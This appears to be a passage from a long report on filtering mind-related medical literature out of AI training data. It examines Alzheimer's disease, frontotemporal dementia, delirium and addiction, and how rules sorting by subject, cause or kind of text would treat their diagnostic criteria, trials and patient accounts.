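The International Working Group, a panel of dementia specialists mostly from Europe and the Americas, objects to diagnosing cognitively healthy people with Alzheimer's disease. In *Alzheimer Disease as a Clinical-Biological Construct* (Dubois, Villain and colleagues, 2024), the group requires both an abnormal biomarker and measurable cognitive problems of a recognised kind for a diagnosis. It would tell most people who have only the biomarker that they are at risk.

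The group's main evidence is that most of these people never develop dementia. A 65-year-old man with amyloid in his brain has an estimated 21.9 percent lifetime risk of Alzheimer's dementia, only 1.7 times the risk of a man without amyloid. In one set of studies, 17 percent of healthy people with amyloid alone developed mild cognitive impairment within six years. Dubois and colleagues see no benefit in giving people a frightening diagnosis of an illness they will probably never experience. The researchers also expect commercial blood tests to reach healthy people whatever the guidelines recommend.

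Reisa Sperling, a neurologist in the Alzheimer's Association workgroup, answers in *Alzheimer's Disease Begins Years Before Symptoms* (2026) that doctors diagnose cancer, diabetes and heart disease before symptoms appear. She argues that a person who already has a disease is at risk of its symptoms, not of the disease itself. She finds it inconsistent that the International Working Group makes an exception for healthy carriers of certain mutations by saying they have "presymptomatic" Alzheimer's. More than half of healthy people with high levels of both amyloid and tau develop cognitive impairment or dementia within five years, and Sperling fears that waiting for greater certainty would mean treating them too late.

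The two sides' figures are compatible because they describe different groups of people. Jack and colleagues cite an analysis in which amyloid alone raised the rate of progression to dementia by half, while amyloid with tau across the outer brain raised it about 40-fold. Both sides advise against testing healthy people outside research. Much of the dispute is about what to call people with amyloid but little tau, though Frisoni (2026), in *International Work Group (IWG)*, denies that the differences are "just semantics".

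He has a point about drug trials. If abnormal proteins are the disease, a company could argue that a drug works because it removes them. Dubois and colleagues warn that trials in healthy people might then use a biomarker as the main measure of success. They would instead require proof that the drug protects memory and daily life. A developer who wanted as little training data about minds as possible might welcome trials judged by biomarkers, but these could easily mislead a medical model. At a high dose, the drug gantenerumab cleared about as much amyloid as aducanumab, which US regulators had approved, so a model trained only on the scans would classify gantenerumab as a success even though it did not help patients.

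### Half a point out of eighteen

Most trials in early Alzheimer's therefore measure what patients can remember and do. The usual scale is the Clinical Dementia Rating Sum of Boxes (CDR Sum of Boxes). A clinician interviews the patient and someone who knows the patient well, often a spouse or child. The clinician then rates six areas: memory, orientation in time and place, judgement and problem solving, community affairs, home and hobbies, and personal care. Each area is a "box" scored from 0 (healthy) to 3 (severe), and the six scores are added to give a total from 0 to 18.

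The relative's account is very important. The clinician might ask a daughter what her father did last weekend, then ask him the same question to see how much he remembers. The daughter also has to say whether he still behaves appropriately with others, which counts towards the judgement box.

The ADAS-Cog, the cognitive part of the Alzheimer's Disease Assessment Scale, depends more on the patient's own performance. Its tasks include recalling a list of words, naming objects, copying shapes and following instructions. The original version has 11 parts and is scored from 0 to 70, with higher scores for worse performance, and later versions add tasks. The other half of the full scale covers tearfulness, delusions and hallucinations, but most trials of drugs against amyloid don't use it.

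Lecanemab, an antibody that removes amyloid, is one of the few such drugs to have slowed decline on these scales. In *Lecanemab in Early Alzheimer's Disease*, van Dyck, Swanson and colleagues (2023) gave 1,795 people either the drug or a placebo for 18 months. The CDR Sum of Boxes worsened by 1.21 points on lecanemab and by 1.66 on placebo, a difference of 0.45. On a 90-point, 14-part version of the ADAS-Cog, the difference was 1.44 points. Another antibody, donanemab, did slightly better in its own trial, with a difference of 0.7 points on the CDR Sum of Boxes.

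It is hard to say whether a patient would notice a difference of 0.45 points. The smallest step in any of the six areas is half a point, so the average benefit is a little less than one step in one area. Assuming a steady decline, patients on placebo took about five months to get that much worse. A family might value five months even if nobody could see the difference on a given day.

Andrews, Desai and colleagues estimated in 2019 that clinicians consider a patient's decline meaningful once the score has worsened by about 1 point in mild cognitive impairment or 1.6 points in mild dementia. Lecanemab's average benefit of 0.45 points is well below both. But those thresholds describe change in one person, and an average can hide large differences between people. If 45 patients in 100 each kept a point they would otherwise have lost, and the other 55 gained nothing, the average benefit would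 also be 0.45.

In April 2026, a review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools evidence from medical trials, concluded that drugs against amyloid make no meaningful difference to patients. It covered 17 trials and 20,342 people, according to Fox News' *Alzheimer's drugs slammed as 'ineffective' in major review, but critics push back*. The drugs also probably raised the risk of swelling and bleeding in the brain. Eisai, which makes lecanemab, objected that the reviewers had combined approved drugs with ones that had failed. Newsmax's *Alzheimer's Drugs Provide No Meaningful Benefit* (2026) lists the drugs reviewed, which include several that had already failed, such as solanezumab and bapineuzumab.

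Eisai's objection is a good reason to distrust the pooled average as a guide to lecanemab, but it doesn't settle whether patients notice lecanemab's own result of 0.45 points. The Alzheimer's Association asked Cochrane to withdraw the review and complained, among other things, that it lacked patients' perspectives, which no scan can supply.

A newer drug, diranersen, which acts on tau, may make the argument easier to settle. *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline*, a Newsweek report (Volpe, 2026), describes interim results from a mid-stage trial in which the most promising dose produced a difference of 1.09 points after 96 weeks. Patients on the drug still got worse, and larger trials would need to confirm the result.

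These trials are as easy to accept into a biomedical corpus as depression trials, because both report average scores. A strict filter would probably remove interviews that would show whether families noticed a benefit, though these are more revealing.

### When the symptom is a loss of empathy

Behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia damages the frontal lobes and the front part of the temporal lobes, often before age 65. Early on, many patients have a fairly good memory, but their families notice a change of character.

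Most specialists use criteria that Rascovsky, Hodges and colleagues published in 2011 in *Sensitivity of revised diagnostic criteria for the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia*. A patient who is getting steadily worse has "possible" disease if at least three of these six features are present:

- disinhibition, such as rude remarks or reckless spending
- apathy
- loss of sympathy or empathy
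- repetitive, compulsive or ritual behaviour
- changes in eating, such as a craving for sweets
- poor planning on cognitive tests, with memory and spatial skills relatively intact

The empathy criterion covers a weaker response to other people's needs and feelings, and a loss of warmth or interest in people. For example, a man might ask what is for dinner just after his daughter tells him she has cancer. To count this as a symptom, a doctor needs some idea of what a father would normally feel, what the daughter expected from him, and whether he was always like this.

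A "probable" diagnosis also requires a decline in the patient's ability to manage daily life and a scan showing shrinkage or low activity in the affected regions. A "definite" one requires a known mutation or a sample of brain tissue that shows the disease. Rascovsky and colleagues tested the criteria for "possible" disease, which are mostly behavioural symptoms, on patients whose disease an autopsy had confirmed. The criteria identified 86 percent of these patients, compared with 53 percent for an older set.

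Most living patients with other dementias have no equivalent of the Alzheimer's blood tests, and Jessen and Broich note that biomarkers for these conditions are less advanced. They also criticise ICD-11 for following the specialists' criteria for frontotemporal dementia only loosely. An amyloid test can still help rule out Alzheimer's, which has an uncommon behavioural form that can look like frontotemporal dementia.

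Doctors often mistake the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia for a psychiatric illness. Woolley, Khan and colleagues reported in 2011 that about half of their patients with this dementia had previously received a psychiatric diagnosis. Helping doctors avoid this mistake requires knowledge of how depression, bipolar disorder and schizophrenia present, so removing psychiatry from a system's training data would make it worse at identifying a neurological disease.

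### The faux pas test

Neurologists and psychologists also test these patients' theory of mind directly. One common method is the faux pas test, which Stone, Baron-Cohen and Knight introduced in 1998. The examiner reads the patient short stories, and in some of them a character says something awkward without realising it.

In an invented story of this type, a man showing a new colleague around the office tells her that the accounts department was a disaster until its old manager finally retired. She replies that the old manager is her mother. The examiner asks whether anyone said something they shouldn't have, why they shouldn't have said it, and why they did. The patient must recognise that the man didn't know the old manager was her mother and that the colleague probably felt hurt. Other questions, such as which department the man was talking about, check that the patient has followed the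 story.

Gregory, Lough and colleagues (2002) used this test and three others in *Theory of mind in patients with frontal variant frontotemporal dementia and Alzheimer's disease*. "Frontal variant" was then the usual name for the behavioural variant. They compared 19 patients with this variant to 12 people with Alzheimer's disease and 16 healthy people.

The frontotemporal patients did badly on questions about what the characters in the faux pas stories knew and felt, but answered the factual questions well. The Alzheimer's patients had trouble remembering the facts but could still work out what had gone wrong between the characters. The frontotemporal patients also did poorly on the other three tests, which involved false beliefs and judging emotions from photographs of eyes. The Alzheimer's patients failed only one of these, a test of understanding what one character thinks another believes,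 which demands a lot of short-term memory.

The groups were small, but their opposite patterns are more informative than a low score, because both groups should have failed the same questions if the stories were too hard for people with dementia. Gregory and colleagues also found that the patients with the worst theory of mind tended to have the most damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. In 2015, Bora, Walterfang and Velakoulis pooled later studies and again found a larger deficit in frontotemporal dementia than in Alzheimer's.

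### Social understanding in parts

Cognitive neurologists try to work out what each part of the brain does by studying what people lose when it is damaged. To study social understanding this way, they divide it into abilities that can fail separately, design a test for each, and relate the scores to the site of the damage.

For example, *Two systems for empathy* (Shamay-Tsoory, Aharon-Peretz and Perry, 2009) describes a study of people with brain injuries. Damage to one frontal region mainly reduced their tendency to share another person's emotion, while damage to a second mainly reduced their ability to work out what that person was thinking. Readers learn that someone can understand a victim without feeling anything for them, and how to tell the two abilities apart.

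Psychiatric texts are seldom as explicit about theory of mind as papers on frontotemporal dementia. The criteria for depression list guilt and hopelessness but don't explain how one person recognises them in another. A psychiatrist's account of a patient may depend on theory of mind in every sentence without describing it. Papers on frontotemporal dementia describe it as a set of operations, such as keeping track of who knows what, and some print the test stories with the correct answers. Training a language model on these stories is close to giving it worked exercises in the skill that Kumar and Garrabrant would like it to lack.

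A model may still learn little from an explicit account of theory of mind. People learn to speak much more from conversation than from grammar books, and a model may likewise learn to predict people mainly from many ordinary stories. The neurological literature on theory of mind is small compared with the psychiatric literature, and most of it consists of scores and brain scans. Training one model without these papers and another without an equal amount of psychiatric case material would show which matters more for predicting people.

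### Where the four rules put the two diseases

| Rule | Alzheimer's disease | Behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia |
|---|---|---|
| By subject | Stays, as neurology | Stays, with its theory-of-mind tests |
| By cause | Stays, because biomarkers define it | Stays, because the brain visibly degenerates |
| By kind of text | Biomarkers, criteria and trial scores stay; relatives' stories go | Criteria, scans and test scores stay; patients' stories go |
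| No removal | Everything stays | Everything stays |

The subject-based rule gives an odd result for frontotemporal dementia. It removes behavioural neuroscience, so it would remove a study in which healthy volunteers hear the faux pas stories but keep one in which a neurologist reads the same stories to patients. It would also keep an Alzheimer's trial of xanomeline but remove the trials of the same drug in schizophrenia.

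Sorting papers by the cause of disease works well for Alzheimer's because its biomarkers are so good. The rule is less clear for behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia. Some people meet the criteria for possible disease but have normal scans and hardly get worse over many years, and specialists disagree about what is wrong with them. Applied strictly, the rule would remove papers on these people but keep papers on patients with the same behaviour and shrunken frontal lobes. It would also keep the full story of every patient with a confirmed diagnosis, even when it reveals a lot about the patient's marriage.

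The rule that filters texts by kind works about as well for both diseases as it does for depression. It removes, for example, Alois Alzheimer's 1907 report, a case narrative about a woman whose first noticeable symptom was jealousy towards her husband. Little scientific information would be lost, because later papers describe the plaques and tangles in far more detail.

The rule does not clearly cover the faux pas stories, though. They are not accounts of real patients, and they do not teach anyone how to change another person's mind. Formally, they belong to a test that produces a score, and the rule keeps scores. A developer could amend the rule to remove the stories and their answers but keep the results. Users could then still learn from the model that patients with frontotemporal dementia do badly on the test, and a neurologist who wanted to give the test would use the printed booklet.

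## Delirium and acute encephalopathy: two vocabularies for the same patients

Delirium is a disturbance of attention and awareness with a bodily cause, such as an infection, an operation or a drug. It comes on within hours or days and fluctuates, whereas dementia usually develops over years. A woman who chats sensibly with her son at noon may not know where she is by evening. Delirium occurs in about a quarter of older people in hospital, as Tietgen, Behnen and colleagues (2026) note in *The subjective experiences of patients recovering from delirium in acute geriatric care*.

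Delirium is hard to filter because some doctors call it "delirium" and others, often treating very similar patients, write "encephalopathy".

### Five criteria, none of them a feeling

The DSM-5 lists five criteria for delirium, and a patient must meet all five. The current edition, DSM-5-TR, keeps them with minor wording changes.

1. The patient has trouble directing, holding and shifting attention, and is less aware of the surroundings.
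2. The disturbance began within a short time, usually hours or days, is a change from the patient's normal state, and tends to vary during the day.
3. At least one other mental ability, such as memory, language or perception, has also suffered.
4. Dementia or a similar disorder does not explain the problem better, and the patient is not in a coma or close to one.
5. The history, a physical examination or laboratory tests give evidence of a direct bodily cause, such as an illness, a drug, withdrawal from a drug, or a poison.

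The criteria for depression include guilt and hopelessness, which only the patient can report, but delirium requires no such symptom. Either a hallucination or a memory problem, such as forgetting what the nurse said a minute ago, can satisfy the third criterion for delirium.

The fifth criterion is unusual in psychiatry because it makes a bodily cause part of the definition, but doctors do not always find the cause. It remained unclear in 14 of the 77 patients Tietgen and colleagues studied.

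### The consensus of 2020

Before 1980, doctors had dozens of names for delirium, including "ICU psychosis" and "subacute befuddlement", according to *The DSM-5 criteria, level of arousal and delirium diagnosis*, a commentary by the European and American delirium societies. The third edition of the DSM adopted "delirium" to replace them all, but doctors kept using "encephalopathy", which literally means a disease of the brain.

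*Updated nomenclature of delirium and acute encephalopathy* (Slooter, Otte and colleagues, 2020) proposed keeping both terms but giving them different meanings. A panel of specialists, from fields including neurology, psychiatry and intensive care, defined acute encephalopathy as a disease process in the brain that develops in less than four weeks, and usually within days. Doctors infer this process from the clinical state they observe, which may be delirium, coma or subsyndromal delirium, a milder state that does not meet all five criteria for delirium.

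Ten medical societies endorsed the statement, although the American Academy of Neurology affirmed its value only as an educational tool. French intensive care specialists have since used the same definitions in *Management of severe acute encephalopathy in the ICU*. But Wijdicks and Rabinstein (2022), in *What is It Like to be Delirious?*, call the proposed terminology of delirium subjective and unsatisfactory, and argue that usage will determine what the words mean, whatever a panel decides.

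### Papers that do not cite each other

Usage up to 2018 was split between the two terms. Slooter and colleagues searched PubMed for papers published since 1990 and found 5,709 with "delirium" in the title and 13,156 with "encephalopathy", but only 13 with both. "Delirium" was more common in journals of psychiatry, geriatrics, intensive care and anaesthesia, and "encephalopathy" in journals of neurology and general medicine.

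The two groups of researchers also seem to have read little of each other's work. Of roughly 37,000 citations among these papers, just over 1 percent crossed between papers with "delirium" in the title and papers with "encephalopathy" in the title, compared with 13 percent between papers on temporal lobe "epilepsy" and those on temporal lobe "seizures". When Slooter and colleagues read 100 papers of each kind, they found the word "delirium" in one of the encephalopathy papers and "encephalopathy" in two of the delirium papers.

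Some of this separation may be legitimate. Most papers on acute encephalopathy leave out the word "acute", so the search probably also returned papers on chronic brain diseases, which have less to do with delirium.

Suppose a neurologist and a geriatrician each study people in their seventies who become confused during a severe infection. The neurologist publishes a paper on "septic encephalopathy", and the geriatrician publishes one on "delirium in sepsis". A filter that deletes papers containing the names of mental disorders would remove the geriatrician's paper and keep the neurologist's, which probably wouldn't mention delirium at all.

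Researchers sometimes filter papers by keyword too. *Investigating how electroencephalogram measures associate with delirium*, a review of brain-wave recordings, covers only papers found by searching for words beginning with "deliri". The reviewers accept that they probably missed studies under other names, but defend the choice because only delirium has precise criteria. A developer who removed papers on delirium from training data but kept those on encephalopathy would keep the vaguer of the two literatures.

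### Diagnoses in hospital records

The split is wider in American hospital records. *Inpatient Diagnosis of Delirium and Encephalopathy* (Franks, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) counted 10,418 hospital patients diagnosed with delirium between 2011 and 2018, and 87,393 diagnosed with encephalopathy. Delirium's share fell from 20 to 9 percent over those years. Neurologists and internists made both diagnoses more often over time, while psychiatrists diagnosed only delirium more often.

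Money is a likely reason for the two vocabularies. Medicare treated encephalopathy as a more serious complication than delirium and paid hospitals more for it. The Academy of Consultation-Liaison Psychiatry gives the example of a man who became delirious on an antibiotic. The payment system assigned him an expected stay of 3.1 days with a diagnosis of delirium, and 4.1 days if his doctors added toxic encephalopathy for the same condition.

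*Accurately representing the complications and impact of delirium* (2023), published by CHEST, the American College of Chest Physicians, reprints a letter whose signatories ask Medicare to end this difference. The American Delirium Society led the request, and CHEST endorsed it. The signatories have an interest in the outcome, but their argument is reasonable. Delirium has tested criteria, while there is no agreement on how disturbed a patient must be to count as having encephalopathy.

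Doctors' choice of word also depends on how obvious the cause is. In one study, 130 Canadian intensive care doctors read descriptions of three patients who all met the criteria for delirium. About half used the word "delirium" for patients with an obvious medical explanation, while 74 percent used it for the patient without one. The word may be most common in records where the bodily cause is least clear, which would make it a poor search term for finding physiology.

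Many records contain neither term. In *"Pleasantly confused" and missed opportunities for delirium recognition*, Marriott-Statham, Brace and colleagues (2026) collected 331 words and phrases from an Australian hospital's records that staff had used to describe patients' mental state in the day after a screening test. "Delirium" appeared 6 times, "confused" 39 times and "pleasantly confused" 18 times. In a Canadian comparison with full chart reviews, diagnostic codes for delirium had a precision of 98 percent but a recall of only 24 percent, so a filter that relied on them would leave about three quarters of the delirious patients in the corpus.

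### Squeezing a hand at the letter A

Many intensive care patients cannot speak because a breathing tube connects them to a ventilator. Nurses can still test them for delirium with the Confusion Assessment Method for the Intensive Care Unit, or CAM-ICU. *CAM-ICU Worksheet* (Ely, 2002) sets out its four features.

| Feature | What the nurse does | When the feature is present |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sudden or fluctuating change | Compares the patient with their usual state, and checks the past day's records | Either shows a change |
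| 2. Inattention | Reads ten letters aloud, three seconds apart, and asks the patient to squeeze a hand at each A | More than two errors |
| 3. Altered consciousness | Rates the patient on a scale from deep sedation to violent agitation | Any rating except alert and calm |
| 4. Disorganised thinking | Asks four yes-or-no questions, such as whether a stone floats, and gives a two-part command to hold up fingers | More than one error |

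The result is positive if the patient has features 1 and 2 and either 3 or 4. For example, a man who was alert yesterday is drowsy today, which gives him features 1 and 3. He squeezes for only two of the four As in the ten letters and once for an R. These three errors give him feature 2, so the nurse can record delirium without testing feature 4 by asking about the stone.

Cochrane's *How accurate is the CAM-ICU tool for the diagnosis of delirium* pools 25 studies with 2,817 patients, in which an expert had also assessed each patient using the DSM criteria. The test identified 78 percent of the patients with delirium (its sensitivity) and correctly ruled it out in 95 percent of those without (its specificity). In a group of 100 patients, 40 of them delirious, it would find 31, miss 9 and wrongly flag 3. A positive result in this group would be right 91 percent of the time (31 in 34) and a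 negative one 86 percent (57 in 66), so the test looks somewhat better at confirming delirium than at excluding it, although Cochrane considers it most useful for excluding it.

The test's sensitivity was at least 93 percent in an early study at one hospital and 47 percent in a later one, a gap that *Delirium in the ICU* attributes to possible differences in the testers' training. On ordinary wards, nurses often use a shorter test, the 4AT, which checks alertness, orientation, attention and recent change. *Diagnostic accuracy of the 4AT for delirium detection in older adults* reports that its sensitivity and specificity are both 88 percent. *4AT screening for delirium in dementia* reports that specificity falls to 79 percent in patients with dementia. This is presumably because dementia alone can make someone fail the questions.

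### What the test leaves out

A strict filter could keep results from the CAM-ICU's attention test, because the nurse scores it by counting hand squeezes and doesn't need to know what the patient believes. A model trained on a million CAM-ICU results would learn nothing about how a frightened person reasons. The faux pas test for frontotemporal dementia is different, because nobody can mark it without understanding what the characters know and feel.

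Two parts of the procedure require a crude judgement about a person. Someone has to know what the patient is usually like, and the experts who provide the correct answers in accuracy studies have to judge how aware a patient is. Neither judgement requires an account of the patient's thoughts.

Patients' own accounts of delirium often describe what they were thinking. Tietgen and colleagues interviewed 77 patients, with an average age of 82, after the delirium had passed. Sixty-six remembered being confused, 52 had felt afraid or anxious, and 46 had seen things that weren't there. One was convinced that the hospital was a fake and the staff were murderers. Another refused pills because the people offering them did not seem to be doctors.

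The intensive care patients in *I Can Remember Sort of Vivid People…but to Me They Were Plasticine* (Darbyshire, Greig and colleagues, 2016) had similar memories. A woman who could feel a thick pipe in her throat and wires on her arms and legs concluded that she had been kidnapped and taken to a clinic somewhere like Dubai. She was sure her family would be looking for her. A man thought he was something like a washing machine built into a shop, and that people came to adjust him now and again. Darbyshire and colleagues suggest that staff may have been changing his ventilator settings.

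Delirious patients often reach bizarre beliefs through ordinary reasoning. Someone who wakes unable to move or speak, with strangers handling her body, might reasonably suspect that she has been kidnapped. Her story shows how a person builds an explanation from partial evidence, and what she then fears and expects of others. This is much more useful for modeling how people think than a count of how many times she missed the letter A on a bedside attention test.

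These accounts are also medically useful. Patients told Tietgen and colleagues that it helped when staff or relatives talked to them calmly and reminded them where they were, and three who remembered physical restraints described them with horror. A model could learn the resulting advice from a guideline without reading the accounts, but it might then do worse with a man who refuses his pills, since the right response depends on whether he thinks they are poison or feels sick. Both sets of interviews depend on what people remember, and Tietgen and colleagues excluded anyone with known severe dementia, so even the full accounts represent only some patients.

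### Brain waves, drugs and trials

A corpus without the word "delirium" would still contain much of the condition's physiology. An electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, typically shows slower waves in patients with delirium. CHEST cites studies that found raised levels of tau, inflammatory markers, and neurofilament light chain, a protein that damaged nerve fibres release. Known triggers include infection, lack of oxygen and alcohol withdrawal. *Delirium in the intensive care unit* (2008) adds sedatives and painkillers, which doctors can often reduce.

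None of these findings can replace the diagnosis. Slow waves also occur in other conditions, and inflammation is common in sick people who think clearly. Researchers linked certain EEG patterns to more severe delirium by comparing the recordings with bedside assessments. A model trained on the recordings without those assessments would have no way to learn which patients were confused.

Treatment trials would be worse affected. In MIND-USA, a trial in American intensive care units published in 2018, 566 delirious patients received a placebo or one of two antipsychotics, haloperidol or ziprasidone, which doctors also use for schizophrenia. Staff tested the patients for delirium with the CAM-ICU twice a day for up to two weeks. The median number of days alive without delirium or coma was 7.9 on haloperidol, 8.7 on ziprasidone and 8.5 on the placebo, and chance could easily explain the differences.

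Doctors had given haloperidol to agitated patients for decades, and in 2016 Darbyshire and colleagues described it as the first choice in Britain for delirium with agitation. If a filter removed the MIND-USA trial but missed older papers that recommend haloperidol for "confusion" or "encephalopathy", a model would learn the practice without the best evidence against it.

Prevention has been more successful. Hospital programmes that keep older patients walking, sleeping at night and wearing their glasses and hearing aids prevent roughly 40 percent of delirium, according to CHEST. If 200 of 1,000 patients would otherwise become delirious, such a programme prevents about 80 cases. A model that could not learn about delirium might still find shorter hospital stays in the data, but it could not identify delirium as the condition the programmes had prevented.

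Feelings may become more prominent in future trials. *A core outcome set for studies evaluating interventions* reports that half of the 18 survivors and relatives interviewed named emotional distress, such as fear caused by delusions, as an outcome that matters. It is now among the outcomes recommended for every trial of delirium treatment, as Tietgen and colleagues note, though investigators can still report it as a score.

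### Where the four rules put delirium

The rule by subject doesn't clearly settle whether to keep papers on delirium, because delirium is a psychiatric diagnosis but intensive care doctors and geriatricians manage most cases, and MeSH lists it as both neurological and mental. A developer who sorted papers by medical field would keep MIND-USA as intensive care research, while one who deleted papers on every disorder in the DSM would remove it. Either developer could keep neurologists' papers on encephalopathy and remove psychiatrists' papers on the same kind of patient.

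The rule that filters by cause would keep material on delirium, including patients' recollections of it, because delirium by definition has a bodily cause. A man's belief that his nurses are murderers would therefore stay in the corpus if an infection had caused it, but not if he had schizophrenia. Psychosis caused by immune disease raises the same difficulty.

No removal keeps the tests, the trials and the recollections.

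The rule of filtering by kind of text suits delirium even better than depression, because the diagnostic criteria, the CAM-ICU and the main trial results contain almost nothing about what a patient thinks. The rule would need to remove only patients' recollections. The paper by Tietgen and colleagues is harder to filter because it mixes percentages, which the rule would keep, with quotations, which it would remove. Only a token-level filter could keep the finding that two thirds of the patients were afraid while removing what they were afraid of.

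## Addiction: what disappeared when Medicare and Medicaid records were deleted

Addiction has an obvious physical component, which depression lacks. Pharmacologists know which receptors heroin and nicotine act on, and a rat will press a lever to get either drug. But doctors diagnose addiction mostly by asking people about their intentions, their cravings and the trouble their drug use has caused.

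Officials have already filtered addiction out of a large body of medical data. In late 2013, the US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes, began deleting claims that mentioned addiction from the files it supplies to researchers. The deletions also removed a good deal of information about liver disease, HIV and depression.

### Two bodily criteria out of eleven

The DSM calls the diagnosis substance use disorder, and doctors usually keep the word "addiction" for moderate or severe cases. *DSM-5 Criteria for Alcohol and Cannabis Use Disorders* lists the eleven criteria, grouped here by what each mainly describes.

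| Criterion | Mainly describes |
|---|---|
| Needing more of the drug for the same effect (tolerance) | The body |
| Withdrawal symptoms, or taking more of the drug to relieve them | The body |
| Taking more than intended, or for longer | The mind |
| Failed efforts to cut down or control use | The mind |
| Craving | The mind |
| Continuing despite a physical or psychological problem that the drug may have caused | The mind |
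| Spending a great deal of time getting the drug, using it or recovering | Daily life |
| Neglecting duties at work, school or home | Daily life |
| Continuing despite trouble with other people | Daily life |
| Giving up important activities | Daily life |
| Using the drug repeatedly in dangerous situations | Daily life |

A diagnosis requires at least two of the eleven criteria within 12 months. Two or three count as mild, four or five as moderate, and six or more as severe. A person can qualify with any of 2,036 combinations of criteria, of which 502 include neither tolerance nor withdrawal and only one consists of just those two.

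Tolerance and withdrawal alone would be a poor definition of addiction, though they might appeal to a developer who wanted a purely bodily one, which the criteria for depression don't allow. *Controversies in Assessment, Diagnosis, and Treatment of Kratom Use Disorder*, a paper about a plant that some people take as a drug, explains the problem. When the DSM lowered its threshold from three criteria in the previous edition to two, doctors could diagnose people on tolerance and withdrawal alone, and by that standard many patients who take prescribed psychiatric medicines would qualify.

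Suppose a woman has taken morphine for cancer pain for six months. She now needs a higher dose, and she sweats and shakes if she misses one. A man who injects heroin has the same two symptoms, but he has also lost a job over it and has promised his wife three times that he will stop. According to CDC's *Opioid Use Disorder*, the DSM doesn't count tolerance and withdrawal toward a diagnosis in people who take opioids solely under appropriate medical supervision, as the woman does. A blood test can't show whether this exception applies, because the morphine in her blood looks the same whoever supplied it.

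The two bodily criteria, tolerance and withdrawal, also involve the mind a little. In the CDC's wording, tolerance partly means needing much more of the drug to achieve the "desired effect", so a doctor may have to ask what effect the person wanted. Opioid withdrawal includes low mood as well as sweating and diarrhoea.

DSM-5 added craving as a criterion for substance use disorders. *The Classification of Substance Use Disorders* gives several reasons, including that craving often precedes relapse, that some medicines aim to reduce it, and that researchers had studied it in people and animals. Under the wording that the British Columbia Centre on Substance Use reprints in *appendix 2 dsm 5 tr criteria*, people who have met none of the other criteria for a year are in sustained remission from opioid use disorder even if they still crave opioids. Clinicians have to ask patients about craving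 because a urine test can confirm only that they have stopped using the drug.

Little of this would give a model much insight into a particular person. The 2025 paper on alcohol and cannabis used a national survey that asks about each criterion as a yes-or-no question, so each respondent's illness is recorded as eleven ones and zeros. From a million such records, a model could learn that people who neglect their work often also crave the drug, but not what any of them told an employer.

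### A brain disease or a disorder of choice

*Neurobiologic Advances from the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* (Volkow, Koob and McLellan, 2016) makes the best-known case that addiction is a disease of the brain. Nora Volkow was then the director of the US National Institute on Drug Abuse. If addiction were simply a brain disease, a developer could treat it as physiology and keep everything written about it in the training data.

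One account divides addiction into three recurring stages. During intoxication, the drug causes a sharp release of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning what is rewarding, and the person comes to associate the drug with the people and places around them. During withdrawal, everyday pleasures have lost much of their appeal and the brain's stress systems are overactive, so the person takes the drug mainly to stop feeling bad. During craving, changes in the frontal regions of the brain make it harder to resist the urge. Addicted people get a smaller dopamine response from the drug than other people do, which helps explain why many go on taking a drug they no longer enjoy. Researchers used to think their response was unusually large.

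Gene Heyman, a psychologist at Boston College, accepts in *Addiction and Choice* (2013) that drugs change the brain. But he argues that this doesn't show that addicted people use drugs compulsively, because all behaviour has a biological basis, including voluntary behaviour. His evidence that their drug use isn't compulsive is that most of them quit.

Heyman relies on a survey of more than 42,000 Americans. Half of those who had ever been dependent on cocaine had stopped using it at a clinically significant level within four years. For cannabis this took six years, and for alcohol 16. The share of remaining users of each drug who quit was roughly the same every year, about 16 percent for cocaine and 4 percent for alcohol when calculated from these times. Heyman argues that if drugs gradually destroyed the ability to stop, people dependent for ten years should be less likely to quit in the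 next year than people dependent for two. People gave reasons for quitting that included money, fear of the law and wanting their children's respect, and nobody recovers from Alzheimer's disease for such reasons.

Heilig, MacKillop and colleagues (2021), in *Addiction as a brain disease revised*, reply that surveys count many people who were never clearly addicted. They cite a study in which interviewers went back after five years to people who had met the criteria for alcohol dependence at some point in their lives. Such a lifetime diagnosis cannot lapse, yet only about 30 percent of the women and 65 percent of the men from the general population still qualified, compared with 90 percent of the women and 95 percent of the men recruited from treatment units. Some apparent recoveries may therefore be errors of diagnosis. The survey analysis also left out opioids, for which outcomes are much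 worse. After 10 to 30 years, fewer than 30 percent of surviving patients had stably stopped using them.

However, Heilig and colleagues concede to the critics that no brain scan can diagnose addiction and that many of the reported changes in brain structure also occur in other psychiatric disorders. They call the two views "two sides of the same coin" because they see addiction as a brain disease that damages a person's ability to choose. *Beyond the brain circuit*, a 2026 review, also treats the brain changes as real but regards them as adaptations that can reverse in different circumstances.

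The outcome of this dispute matters less to a developer than one might expect, because nobody in it can describe addiction without mentioning what people want, intend and regret. Even Volkow and colleagues' account of the frontal regions is meant to explain how someone can sincerely resolve to stop and still fail. A paper defending the brain-disease view can contain a good deal about minds, while one attacking it can consist mostly of survey percentages.

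The dispute bears on whether addiction has a known bodily cause. Volkow and colleagues say that long-term exposure to a drug is necessary for addiction but far from sufficient, since only about 10 percent of people exposed to addictive drugs develop the severe form. Heroin is therefore a much weaker cause of addiction than the faulty gene is of Huntington's disease.

### What a rat can and cannot show

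Animal research might seem to avoid these problems. In a typical self-administration experiment, a rat presses a lever to receive a dose of cocaine through a tube in a vein. The experimenter can count the presses, require more of them for each dose, or cut off the supply and see how long the rat keeps pressing.

These animal experiments preserve much of the biology. An experimenter can give a drug to some animals and not others to see what it causes, whereas scans of people with addictions can show only that a brain difference and a habit occur together. Volkow and colleagues describe the results at single connections between nerve cells, including which receptors the cells add after repeated doses.

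An animal's circumstances also affect how it responds to drugs. Heilig and colleagues cite experiments in which the chance to spend time with another rat protected rats against addiction-like behaviour, and others in which monkeys' motivation to get cocaine varied with changes in their social rank. Even rats with long experience of cocaine usually choose a sweet drink instead if they can have one. Heyman cites a study in which the probability of switching was about 85 percent, however much cocaine the rats had taken before. In 1940, an experimenter found that chimpanzees normally preferred a banana to morphine but chose morphine when they were in withdrawal.

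Both sides of the dispute over whether addiction is a brain disease cite the experiments in which rats chose a sweet drink over cocaine. Heyman takes them as evidence that cocaine doesn't compel anyone. Heilig and colleagues agree that the animals are choosing, but argue that a diseased brain can make bad choices more likely without making them inevitable.

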